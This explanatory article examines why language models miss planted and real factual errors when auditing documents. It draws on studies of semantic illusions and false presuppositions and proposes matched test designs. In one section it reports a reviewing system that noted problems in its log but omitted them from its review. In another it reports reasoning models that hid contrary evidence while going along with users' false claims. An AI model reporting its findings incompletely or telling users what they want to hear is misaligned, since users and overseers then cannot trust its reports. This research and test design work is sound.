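To test models, the researchers replaced words in genuine articles. In one, they changed the year Apple presented the first iPhone from 2007 to 2004, and in another they moved the 1994 World Cup from the United States to Brazil. They replaced every occurrence of each word so that the article would not contradict itself. This removed the easiest way to find many of the errors, so GPT-5.4 had to rely mostly on memory or on how odd the sentence looked.

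GPT-5.4's F1 score for marking the exact wrong words combines its precision and its recall, or detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 78.7% and a recall of 38.8% give an F1 score of 52%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by marking very little and being right about it. Recall is the share of errors found, so this model found about 39% of the errors, not half.

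On 147 real corrections, the F1 score was 16.9%. If precision had stayed the same, recall would be about 9%, though precision may well have fallen too. The real errors had already got past reporters and editors, so the obvious ones were probably gone. Some also concerned facts that few people outside the story would know. In one, the newspaper had printed a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million. In another, a department manager's surname had one wrong character. The correct facts may never have been in the model's training data, and nothing in either sentence looks strange.

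For the planted errors, the researchers also published a breakdown by kind, using a second test set built from Japanese Wikinews articles. It compares GPT-5.4 with a much smaller model, Qwen3-Swallow-8B, which they had trained on thousands of planted errors. The figures are F1 scores:

| Kind of error | GPT-5.4 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 70.2% | 60.5% |
| Unit or period | 57.1% | 57.5% |
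| Name | 43.7% | 22.0% |
| Opposite word | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| Same-sounding character | 40.8% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary number | 37.3% | 23.5% |
| Date | 34.0% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.4 easily caught numbers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, as when an altered article had SoftBank buying the chip designer Arm for about 300 million yen instead of 3 trillion. This doesn't mean that numbers in general are easier to check than names. The other wrong numbers kept the same number of digits, so they looked as plausible as the wrong years, and GPT-5.4 did a little better on names than on these numbers. Most of the groups have only 100 cases, though, so the difference could be chance.

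After training, the small model matched GPT-5.4 on units and beat it on same-sounding characters, but its score on dates was less than half of GPT-5.4's. A model can learn from examples what an implausible unit looks like, but seeing thousands of wrong dates doesn't teach it when things happened.

### Wrong dates with the source supplied

Missing knowledge can't explain every failure, because a model can miss errors even when it has the source documents. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted 39 errors in a table of facts from ten documents about health and urban planning, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the documents to check it against. In this test, run in autumn 2024, the model found two of the errors and approved nine of ten wrong publication dates.

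| Planted error in the table | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Entries swapped between columns | 0 of 8 |
| Entries swapped between documents | 0 of 10 |
| Random text | 1 of 4 |

The model approved nine wrong publication dates, even though it had the pages that contained the correct ones. It could read those dates, since the same model had extracted all ten correctly from these documents when the researchers asked it to earlier.

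The check was more demanding than the extraction, however. The model received the documents one at a time for the extraction, but for the check it received five at once, along with a large spreadsheet, the review's protocol and a long set of definitions. The prompt also presented the entries as the user's own earlier work. The test can't separate the effect of the workload from a tendency to accept a value that is already filled in.

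These results also don't fit the idea that models miss only errors in small facts. Such a table is meant to record which document supports which finding. Swapping entries between documents defeats that purpose, and the model missed all ten swaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so the rates can't be used to predict what current models would find. It is still worth testing whether a model that extracts facts well also checks them well, since a good extraction score would have given the researchers false confidence in the model's checking.

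### Pointers inside a paper

A wrong reference doesn't always involve another document. It can also be a sentence that sends the reader to the wrong figure. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, included such errors in a test of a checker built on GPT-5. They made three altered copies of each of five AI papers and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in total. The checker found 60.0% of them:

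| Place of the error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Mathematics or formula | 66.7% |
| Table or figure | 61.9% |
| Text | 55.9% |
| Cross-reference | 53.8% |

A cross-reference here is a pointer to an equation, table or figure in the same paper. For example, the checker found a paragraph in one published paper that referred to panels (a) to (d) of Figure 7, which has no such panels. The paragraph should have referred to Figure 2.

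Errors like this are at the bottom of the table even though a checker needs no outside source to find them, but the groups are too small to show that models neglect small references they could check. Ninety errors in four groups average 22 or 23 per group, so a gap of 13 points is about three errors. The researchers ran the checker three times on each copy, which reduces the effect of chance in a single run but does not add errors to the sample. Members of the team also co-wrote all five papers.

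The checker's reports on published papers are more informative about small errors. The researchers reviewed 316 reported problems in 60 papers and confirmed 263 as real mistakes. They judged 86 of these to be substantive, meaning they could change some results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The other 177 were minor, even though the researchers had picked only papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. A model told to list objective mistakes therefore doesn't confine itself to the main finding. The number of minor mistakes it missed in those papers is unknown, so these figures don't give a detection rate.

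The checker caught one of the confirmed mistakes from memory. A paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs of texts, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have used information from training. The error was easier to catch because the figure was off by a factor of 100 and the dataset was well known in the field. A smaller error about an obscure dataset would have been harder to catch.

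### Why a gap between kinds is not a gap in importance

None of these researchers recorded how much each paper or article depended on the detail that was wrong. In Zubeldia and colleagues' examples, several of the numerical errors are in the abstract, where authors put their main results, and several of the citation errors are in background remarks. But one citation error changed a value used in the paper's own analysis, and one numerical error changed only one row of a table. Numerical and citation errors therefore overlap in importance, but nobody has measured how much.

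That overlap is enough to produce a misleading result. Suppose a checker finds 80% of the errors that can be detected from the page alone and 20% of those that require a source, regardless of their importance. These are roughly GPT-5.5's rates for numbers and citations in astrophysics. If nine in ten central errors and three in ten peripheral ones can be detected from the page (these proportions are invented), the checker will find 74% of the central errors and 38% of the peripheral ones. This gap would look exactly like a preference for the main finding.

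Where the evidence allows a rough comparison, it doesn't suggest that systems find more important errors more often. In astrophysics, as in machine learning, Zubeldia and colleagues' systems found a larger share of the mildest general errors, such as typos, than of errors at the next level, which included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results (54% against 41%). A typo matters less than a contradiction, but it can be spotted from a single sentence.

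Models can also miss numerical errors in a paper's central claims. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, each with one error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system reported 27% of the errors. Overlooking numerical inconsistencies was one of the main reasons it missed the rest. GPT-5.5 achieved a much higher 80% to 96% on numbers, but "numerical error" can mean anything from a percentage that doesn't add up to a result that no longer supports its conclusion.

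The detection rate for any kind of error also depends heavily on which examples the tester chooses. Litvak discarded a first set of errors in psychology papers because they were too basic to tell the models apart, then made harder ones, partly by deleting information. Tests of central errors often can't be used to compare how well models detect central errors and wrong citations. Alharbi removed the reference lists from the manuscripts to hide who had written them, so the models couldn't look up cited works there.

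## Finding out why a model missed an error

When a model checks the hospital brief and doesn't flag "Southgate", there are at least four possible reasons. It may have had no access to the correct name, Northfield. It may have had access to the correct name but not used it. It may have passed over the name because the sentence mentions it only as an aside. Or it may have detected the mistake and left it out of its report.

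These failures need different remedies, but they look the same to anyone who reads only the model's report. Supplying the trial's published report helps a model that lacks the fact, but does little for one that found the error and treated it as too small to mention.

Of these failures, only leaving an error out requires the model to weigh how much the hospital matters. The others could still make peripheral errors harder to catch, because peripheral details are often obscure and often appear in asides. A single miss can also have several causes.

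### The information was missing

"Southgate" is a source-dependent error, so a model that knows nothing about the trial can't find it from the brief alone. The best evidence that this happens comes from comparing wrong citations in two fields. Models apparently knew the machine learning literature, while in astrophysics it helped to open the cited papers.

Central facts may also be better known than peripheral ones. A trial's main result appears in abstracts, news stories and later papers, while the hospital's name may appear only in the trial's own report. The result is probably more common in a model's training data, so the model could catch a wrong result and miss a wrong hospital without weighing the importance of either.

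Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether a model has a fact it gets wrong. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to answer trivia questions from memory. They also repeated each question with different wording, different instructions, and different levels of randomness in the model's word choice. If a model got the original question wrong but at least one other version right, they concluded that the fact was available to it. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation.

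When researchers asked each question in ten paraphrases, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations. That share fell to 4% when they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", because the models then expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. A model that lacks a fact can often express uncertainty, but it may need an instruction that allows it to.

Confabulations were also hard to correct. Kim and colleagues tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting wrong answers. Only the methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the confabulations they detected, and that share was only about 20%. The researchers suspect that the outside material often didn't contain the fact the model lacked.

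A single right answer is weak proof of knowledge, though. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, and that its guesses are independent. Over ten versions of a question, its chance of at least one lucky guess is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%

In the test, for the typical question that a model could answer in at least one wording, Gemma was right in only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama in 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, especially where there were few plausible alternatives, as when the answer is a recent year. Counting how often a model answers correctly is safer than checking whether it ever does.

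Missing information also can't explain a miss when the model had what it needed to find the error. Examples are the wrong publication dates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved and the reversed trends in Alharbi's test.

### The model knew the fact but didn't use it

People often overlook errors that they have the knowledge to catch. When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", including many who know that the Ark was Noah's. A semantic illusion is a failure to notice a wrong word in a sentence despite knowing the correct fact.

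Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the effect in 1981, with four questions of this kind. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the facts and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. The illusion occurs only if the wrong name resembles the right one, and it disappeared when Nixon was used in place of Moses.

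One explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare only parts of a sentence with what they remember and accept a fit that is close enough. They may miss that Moses has replaced Noah in a question about the ark because both are biblical figures and everything else in the question fits the story.

People might instead notice the wrong name and answer anyway to be cooperative. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some people to take the questions literally and others to ignore small slips. If people had been noticing the slips, taking the questions literally should have been easier, but it was harder. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an answer to every question, and their 98 students still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong with them. In later experiments, a chance to win or lose money reduced the illusion only slightly. Neither politeness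 nor a lack of effort seems to explain the illusion.

Emphasis makes some difference. In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true. The error rate fell to 26.5%, but the task had changed along with the position of the name. In a table of these experiments, Buttner (2002) notes that Erickson and Mattson did not consider focus the root cause of the illusion.

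Bredart and Modolo later tested emphasis more directly. *Hungarian Structural Focus*, a study of emphasis and memory, reports that people caught the error more often when the sentence stressed the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". *Good enough processing*, a review of research on shallow reading, describes a similar result in which readers had more trouble noticing that a word in a text had changed when the word was unstressed and the new word was related to the old one.

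"Southgate" is hard to notice for both reasons. It is as believable a hospital name as Northfield, and it comes in an unstressed phrase after Marsh's name. A tester who swaps a name for a similar one is in effect creating a semantic illusion.

#### Semantic illusions in language models

Early language models were very prone to missing false details in questions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used 50 new questions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Familia church in Madrid, when the church is actually in Barcelona. If a model answered "Gaudí" without objecting, the researchers reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model knew the location.

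GPT-3 (davinci-003) missed the error in 72% of the questions, compared with 64% for people. The comparison is rough because the researchers describe the follow-up question only for the models. The 72% figure is also out of date, since ChatGPT-3.5 handled 74% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 handled 88%.

The GPT-3 model's share of correct responses rose from 18% to 54% when Hagendorff and colleagues added the instruction "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions". After ten or more solved examples, it exceeded 64%. The model therefore had many of the facts but didn't use them until the instruction or examples prompted it to.

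An early 2023 version of ChatGPT did far worse in a different test. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, told it to say "wrong" if a trivia question contained an error. ChatGPT flagged 13% of the errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one, as when a question described Snoopy as a cat, and 17% when it was more distant, as when Snoopy became a mouse. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed items that earlier papers had used as examples. They also don't report checking whether ChatGPT had the correct information for each question, so missing information could account for some of the misses.

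Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any confident wrong answer that some rewording, instruction or setting corrects. These errors made up 62% of the wrong answers in their test, but that figure doesn't measure how often models overlook a wrong word. The broader category is still useful because the errors in it are easier to fix. Methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the ones they detected, compared with 4% of the confabulations.

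The main weakness of this explanation is that most of its evidence comes from single questions. GPT-4's 88% suggests that the classic illusion is no longer a serious problem when a model sees one short sentence. But in a forty-page report, a wrong name is surrounded by hundreds of other statements, and a model may fail to recall a fact that it would easily recall when asked a single question.

### The error was in background material

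The same two facts about Marsh can go into a sentence in different ways:

> Dr Helen Marsh, who works at Southgate General Hospital, ran a trial of follow-up phone calls.
>
> Dr Helen Marsh, who ran a trial of follow-up phone calls, works at Southgate General Hospital.

The first sentence is about the trial and mentions the hospital as an aside. If someone replied "No, that's not true", most listeners would think they were denying that the trial took place. After the second sentence, the same reply would be about the hospital. Linguists call the content of the main clause "at issue", meaning that it is up for discussion, and the content of the aside "not at issue".

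A presupposition is another kind of background material, which a sentence takes for granted and doesn't assert. "Marsh regretted moving the trial to Southgate" presupposes that she moved it there. "Marsh didn't regret moving the trial to Southgate" presupposes the same thing. Checking whether an implication remains when the sentence is negated is a standard way to recognise a presupposition.

Listeners often accept a plausible presupposition without comment. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says they have to take their dog to the vet. A listener who didn't know they had a dog would probably accept that they do, but would be more likely to question a penguin.

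Sentence position could explain part of the suspected gap in how often models correct central and peripheral errors. Writers usually put findings in main clauses and names, dates and affiliations in asides. A model that checked asides less carefully would therefore miss more peripheral errors, even if it did not distinguish important facts from unimportant ones.

#### Evidence that models favour the main clause

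Kim and Misra (2025) tested whether models are sensitive to this distinction in *Hey, wait a minute*. They used 300 sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" and ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote separate replies to the two halves of a sentence. Kim and Misra then rejoined the halves and calculated which replies had a higher probability under the model.

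The models preferred replies to the main clause. Its position at the end of the sentence didn't fully explain this, because the preference was weaker for "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", which gives both facts equal standing. The preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training. It was weaker when the reply began with "Hey, wait a minute", which people use to object to background information.

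Kim and Misra measured which replies were likely, not which errors the models detected. A model could assign a higher probability to a reply about the librarian's fame and still identify a false statement about pasta if someone asked it to check the sentence.

#### Evidence from false presuppositions

Tests with false presuppositions come closer to error detection. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked GPT-4o about the positions of German political parties. Some questions were direct, such as whether the far-right AfD supports permanent border controls between EU countries, which it does. Others contained a false presupposition, such as whether voters resented the party's lack of support for such controls.

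GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1% of its answers to the loaded ones. The first figure overstates what the model knew, since the direct questions were yes-or-no and guessing would have scored 50%. To isolate the facts it did know, the researchers looked separately at those for which it had answered all six direct questions correctly. It rejected false presuppositions about these facts more often, but did so on all three attempts for only about 53% of the loaded questions.

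Sieker and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on less plausible presuppositions, and it did much better. The prompts took for granted that a party's leader had been active at a rival party's conference, for instance by giving a speech or holding a language course. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these presuppositions, so it can catch some errors even when they are in the background of a prompt. The two tests used different facts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from implausibility, but the "Southgate" error is closer to the plausible kind.

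Models that reason at length before answering still leave many false claims unchallenged. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article that supports the claim with evidence. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. For the most forceful demands, 37% to 70% of false claims went unchallenged.

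These rates come from user questions rather than documents under audit, so they don't measure how often a checker would miss errors. A demand for an article supporting a claim encourages the model to go along with it, while a request for a list of errors encourages it to object. Sathyanathan and colleagues also varied how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim, which is different from moving it from the main clause to an aside. The increase in unchallenged claims may come from a tendency to agree with users. GPT-4o seems to have that tendency too. In the test by Lachenmaier and colleagues, it answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no".

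The evidence for this explanation is therefore indirect. Models favour the main clause in conversation, and they let many false assumptions pass when they are doing another task. Neither result shows that a model told to find errors would catch the wrong hospital in the second sentence about Marsh and miss it in the first.

### The model noticed the error and left it out

Working notes can sometimes show what a model noticed but left out of its final report. *ProReviewer* describes a reviewing system that reads a paper in steps and keeps a log of claims, questions and observations. Each claim has a status, such as "supported" or "weak", which the system can change as it reads on. The final review must cite entries from the log.

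The researchers examined the logs and reviews for 150 of the planted errors that the system had failed to report, 50 each from conclusions, results and findings. For 44% of the missed errors in conclusions, the inconsistency appeared in the log but not in the review. In one example, the log listed a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the review listed only missing comparisons and too few tests of the method's components.

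The system reported 27% of the planted errors in conclusions. If it had also reported those it noted only in its log, the rate would have more than doubled to about 59% (27% plus 44% of the remaining 73%). The estimate is rough because it depends on only 50 cases and assumes that each log entry was specific enough to count.

These errors were in conclusions, so the system was leaving out central problems as well as trivial ones. Its training may be partly responsible, because it was not rewarded for reporting every problem it had logged. The rewards required at least one weakness per review and favoured technical depth, criticism tied to the paper's content and an overall score close to the human one.

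The logs also show that a single system can miss errors for different reasons, not only omission. For about half of the missed errors in results, the system had never compared the altered value with the relevant table or figure. When the researchers changed a table entry so that a new method no longer beat its rival, the system still logged the claimed improvement as supported. Of the 50 missed findings, 12 reversed cause and effect, and the reviews mentioned only three of these, all vaguely.

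A log can contain errors too. Two reviewers checked 172 log entries that the system had cited in its reviews and found that 87.2% matched the paper. The others included numbers from the wrong row of a table and explanations that weren't in the paper. The test is also of little use for studying wrong names and references, because the system can't check citations.

Reasoning models also produce working notes in the text they write before the answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read this text for 240 answers in which two models had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, and in 43% it showed the model misrepresenting facts, leaving out contrary evidence or selecting what supported the claim. Expressing uncertainty is weaker evidence than logging a specific inconsistency, but here too the final answer could hide a problem that had come up earlier.

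Without such notes, omission is hard to prove, because a request for closer checking may also make a model search more thoroughly.

### Attention measurements

Language models have a mechanism that researchers call attention. As a model processes each piece of text, it draws on earlier pieces in different proportions, which researchers can measure in models whose internals are public. A low value for "Southgate" might seem to show that the model overlooked the hospital's name.

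The results in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) should discourage this reading. Nguyen and Salim gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believed X. The right answer was always yes, but the models often said no when X was false, apparently because they judged whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

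For the false claims, the researchers measured how much attention the last piece of the prompt gave to the statement X. All ten models gave X more attention before wrong answers than before right ones. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the claim.

That still didn't show that attention caused the mistakes, so Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention to X while the models wrote their answers. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4% in Llama 3.1 8B but by only one point in Qwen 3.5 9B, and the effects in the other eight models were smaller, mixed or absent. An instruction not to check the facts helped much more. For phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", it raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% across the ten models.

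Attention and mistakes can rise together because something else causes both, which here could be the model treating a question about belief as a question about fact. Attention averaged over the whole model is also weak evidence of what the model did with the information. The model could attend strongly to "Southgate" without comparing it with Northfield. It could also have processed the name earlier, so low attention just before the answer wouldn't show that it had missed the name. Anyone can get better evidence by changing one thing in the text or the instructions and seeing whether the answer changes.

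### Five probes for the wrong hospital

Suppose the Northfield trial were real and a model had checked the brief without objecting to "Southgate". Each probe below changes one thing about the task. The tester should start a new conversation for every attempt, so that the model can't use its earlier answers, and repeat each probe several times, because one success may be luck. For the probes that ask for errors, the tester should also run the same check on a copy that correctly says "Northfield", because a model that objects to both names equally often hasn't found the error.

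The question about the fact should be open. "Was it Southgate?" invites agreement, and it also supplies the wrong answer.

| Probe | How to apply it to the brief | If the model gets it right | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the fact alone | "At which hospital did Dr Helen Marsh run her 2021 trial of follow-up calls? Say if you don't know." | If it regularly answers "Northfield", it had the fact, and missing information is not the main cause. | If it says it doesn't know, or names various hospitals, missing information is the likely cause. |
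| Show the sentence alone | Give it only the first sentence, with "Southgate", and the original request for errors. | The model could apply the fact to a short text. Something about the longer text got in the way. | If it knew the fact, the length of the brief is not the main problem. A semantic illusion, the background position or a high reporting threshold could still explain the miss. |
| Move the detail into the main clause | Keep the whole brief, but begin with "Dr Helen Marsh's 2021 trial took place at Southgate General Hospital." | The background position probably helped to hide the error. | If it knew the fact, the position is not enough to explain the miss. |
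| Ask for every problem, however small | Keep the original brief and add this to the request. | The model may have left the error out the first time, or it may have searched harder this time. Working notes from the first run could show which. | A high reporting threshold is a less likely cause. |
| Supply the source | Attach the trial's published report and ask the model to check the brief against it. | The model can make the comparison. If it couldn't name the hospital alone, missing information explains the miss. If it could, it needed a reminder of what it knew. | The model didn't make the comparison or didn't report the result. Ask it to copy the hospital's name from the report, to make sure that it can find it there. |

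The results are easiest to interpret together. If the model names Northfield when asked, misses "Southgate" in the original sentence and catches it when it is moved to the main clause, the wording is the most likely cause. If the model doesn't know the hospital and catches the error only when given the trial's report, rewording the brief or asking for smaller problems won't help. If moving the name to the main clause and asking for every problem both expose the error, the probes can't show whether the aside made the name easier to overlook or made a mistake the model noticed seem too minor to report.

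## Designing a test that separates importance from difficulty

Neither Teo and colleagues nor Zubeldia and colleagues changed how much a fact matters while keeping everything else about the error the same. The cleanest test would put the same mistake into two nearly identical documents, one whose conclusion depends on the fact and one that only mentions it. The tester also needs unaltered copies of both, because a model that finds fewer peripheral errors may just be more reluctant to report them.

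### Why tests of serious errors can't show a gap

FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, contains only errors meant to break a key claim. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the 713 errors with ten guesses and 9% with one. Without peripheral errors, such as wrong dates, for comparison, these figures can't show whether models catch central errors more often.

The way the researchers chose the errors would also distort a comparison between central and peripheral errors. GPT-5 proposed 9,154 errors, and only 632 passed the filters, which mostly removed errors that were too easy. In the last filter, the model that had planted an error tried to find it, and the researchers discarded the error if the model succeeded. That makes sense for a hard benchmark. But if a model finds 80% of central errors and 40% of peripheral ones, and the tester discards every error the model finds, both groups contain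 only errors the model has already missed, and most of the gap disappears.

SPOT, a benchmark of real errors, has a similar limit because it omits small mistakes that nobody bothered to correct. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors from 83 papers. Each error had been acknowledged by the paper's authors and had led to a correction (59 errors) or a retraction (32). The researchers also removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material, which excludes most wrong citations. OpenAI's o3 did best, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched one on the list.

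A difference in detection rates between retractions and milder corrections could come from how well a model reads images rather than from how important the errors are. The retractions are mostly for faulty equations and proofs, while many of the other errors are duplicated images. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs and none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

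### Choosing documents and rating their statements

The documents should be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise the model may detect the change by recalling the original text, without checking anything. Xi and colleagues used papers first posted after January 2025, but the training data of one of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran to March 2025 and so may have included some of those papers. A model with web access could also find the original online, as Teo and colleagues warn, so the tester should block that page or at least record which pages the model opens.

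A new document can include old facts that the model may already know. For example, a report from last week may mention where a famous 2005 trial took place. A test of source-dependent errors needs some facts like this, because otherwise it would mostly measure whether the model can look things up.

Before any errors are planted, at least two people should rate how much each checkable statement matters. They need to know who the document is for, and they can all answer the same question, such as "If this statement were false, would the main recommendation still stand?" For long papers, an argument map can replace the raters, although a statement's distance from the main claim is only a rough measure of its importance. The main comparison should exclude statements on which the raters disagree.

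Raters have to judge each detail's importance before they see which errors the model missed, because knowing the errors could influence their ratings. Someone who has just seen a model miss "Southgate" may be more inclined to call the hospital's name a minor detail.

### Placing the same fact twice

Even with careful ratings, central and peripheral statements in real documents tend to be about different things. Matched placement avoids this by using one fact in both roles. Here are two short briefs about the invented Northfield trial:

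> In 2021 Dr Helen Marsh ran a trial of follow-up phone calls at Northfield General Hospital. Within thirty days, 20% of patients with ordinary care were back in hospital, compared with 15% of those who got the calls. Every hospital in the region should offer the calls.

> In 2021 Dr Helen Marsh ran a trial of follow-up phone calls at Northfield General Hospital. Within thirty days, 20% of patients with ordinary care were back in hospital, compared with 15% of those who got the calls. The region's training centre for these calls should open at the hospital that ran the trial.

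The two briefs differ only in their last sentence. If the tester changes Northfield to Southgate, the recommendation to offer the calls still stands in one brief, but in the other the training centre opens at the wrong hospital. The model needs the same knowledge to find the error in either brief, and the wrong name is equally plausible in both.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study when models recommend an action. The researchers asked models whether it was wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require knowing what a humidifier does, so a lack of that knowledge can't explain a difference between a model's answers.

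Sieker and colleagues point out that presenting a fact as shared knowledge can distract from an error in it, so the sentence that contains the fact should have the same wording in both documents. A matched test may underestimate the gap in ordinary documents, though, because small facts in them are often in asides.

Some facts won't be clearly central in one brief and peripheral in the other. The readmission rates are central to the first brief, but they aren't quite peripheral to the second, because the case for a training centre depends on the calls working. The raters should therefore also check the finished pairs before anyone alters them.

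Short briefs may also be too easy. The test can't show a gap if a model catches every error in both versions, or if it catches none. Putting the brief inside a longer report, with the same surrounding pages in both versions, makes the task harder and more like real use.

### Crossing importance with checkability and kind

The same pair can also show how much depends on whether the error is checkable from the text. The tester adds the sentence "Northfield's nurses made all the calls" to one copy of each brief. In those copies, "Southgate" is an internal contradiction. In the others, it is a source-dependent error. The table gives invented detection rates for two models:

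| Copy with "Southgate" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training centre, with the nurses' sentence | 80% | 90% |
| Offering the calls, with the nurses' sentence | 80% | 70% |
| Training centre, without it | 20% | 30% |
| Offering the calls, without it | 20% | 10% |

Both models find half of the errors overall, and both do 60 points better when the text contains a contradiction. Only model B does better when the name matters, by 20 points. A test that compared central contradictions with peripheral errors that need a source to check would show a large gap for both models, 60 points for A and 80 for B.

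The tester then repeats this with numbers, dates and citations. Four kinds of fact, two placements and two levels of checkability make 16 combinations. A citation error can also be an internal contradiction, for example if the text says Okafor studied tablets but the title in the reference list is about missed appointments.

The main result is the average difference between the two placements:

D = average of (C − P)

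For each fact, C is the share of central-placement runs in which the model finds the error, and P is the same share for peripheral-placement runs. D is 0 for model A and 20 points for model B. The tester should also report D separately for contradictions and source-dependent errors, since importance might affect only one of them.

### Planting the errors

A program can confirm that an edit changed only the intended words, but a person still has to check that the new statement is false. It could be true if, for example, Southgate was a second site in the trial. When Xi and colleagues had people check a sample of their planted errors, 53 of 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 from GPT-5 were valid. Some of the invalid ones only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. If invalid edits are more common in one placement, they will look like misses and create a false gap between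 placements.

The altered sentence also has to fit its surroundings. Raters examined 50 of the contradictions Teo and colleagues planted and judged that 34% didn't fit well with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A clumsy edit gives the model a clue unrelated to the fact. In a matched pair, the clue is mostly the same in both documents, which is another reason to prefer this design.

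Next, the tester counts the passages that conflict with each error, including tables, figures and the reference list. The counts should be equal in the two placements, which takes some work because writers repeat their main points. If a training-centre report names Northfield in its title, summary and conclusion, the tester can change those mentions too, or add the same number of mentions to the other report.

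Each copy should contain few errors, ideally only one for the main comparison. If a copy contains both a wrong result and a wrong hospital, the model may report only the wrong result. That effect is worth studying in a separate test, where the tester plants the small error alone in one copy and alongside a large error in another.

The model should also check a clean copy of every document, with the same instructions and the same number of runs.

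Finally, the tester checks whether the model knows each fact by asking for it several times in separate conversations. Missing knowledge is unlikely to create a gap within a matched pair, but it can make the overall gap smaller. Suppose a model has no sources to consult, knows half of the facts and shows a 20-point gap on those. It will miss nearly all the errors in the other half in both placements, so the overall gap will be only about 10 points. The tester should therefore report results for known and unknown facts separately.

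A test of whether a model can detect an error in a claim shown alone also needs correct claims. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models single claims, some with impossible statistics, and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every valid claim too, so the researchers gave credit only for naming the specific flaw. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 always caught an impossibly narrow confidence interval in a business example. When it had to estimate a figure from four sources, one of which was the same kind of claim, it questioned the interval in its reasoning in only 15% of cases.

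### Sensitivity and the reporting threshold

A lower detection rate for peripheral errors can mean two things. The model may be worse at telling wrong details from right ones, or it may need more evidence before it reports a detail. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a rate to a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates wrong statements from correct ones. The value c describes the reporting threshold, and a higher c means the model reports problems less readily.

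Suppose a model finds 80% of the central errors and flags 5% of the correct central statements. It finds only 30% of the peripheral errors. What this means depends on how many correct peripheral statements it flags:

| Statements | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Peripheral, few false alarms | 30% | 0.2% | 2.35 | 1.70 |
| Peripheral, as many false alarms | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |

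With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the model recognises wrong details almost as well as wrong main points but reports far fewer of them, so the 50-point gap comes almost entirely from its threshold for reporting errors. If a new instruction made it flag 5% of correct details, the formula predicts that it would find about 76% of the wrong ones.

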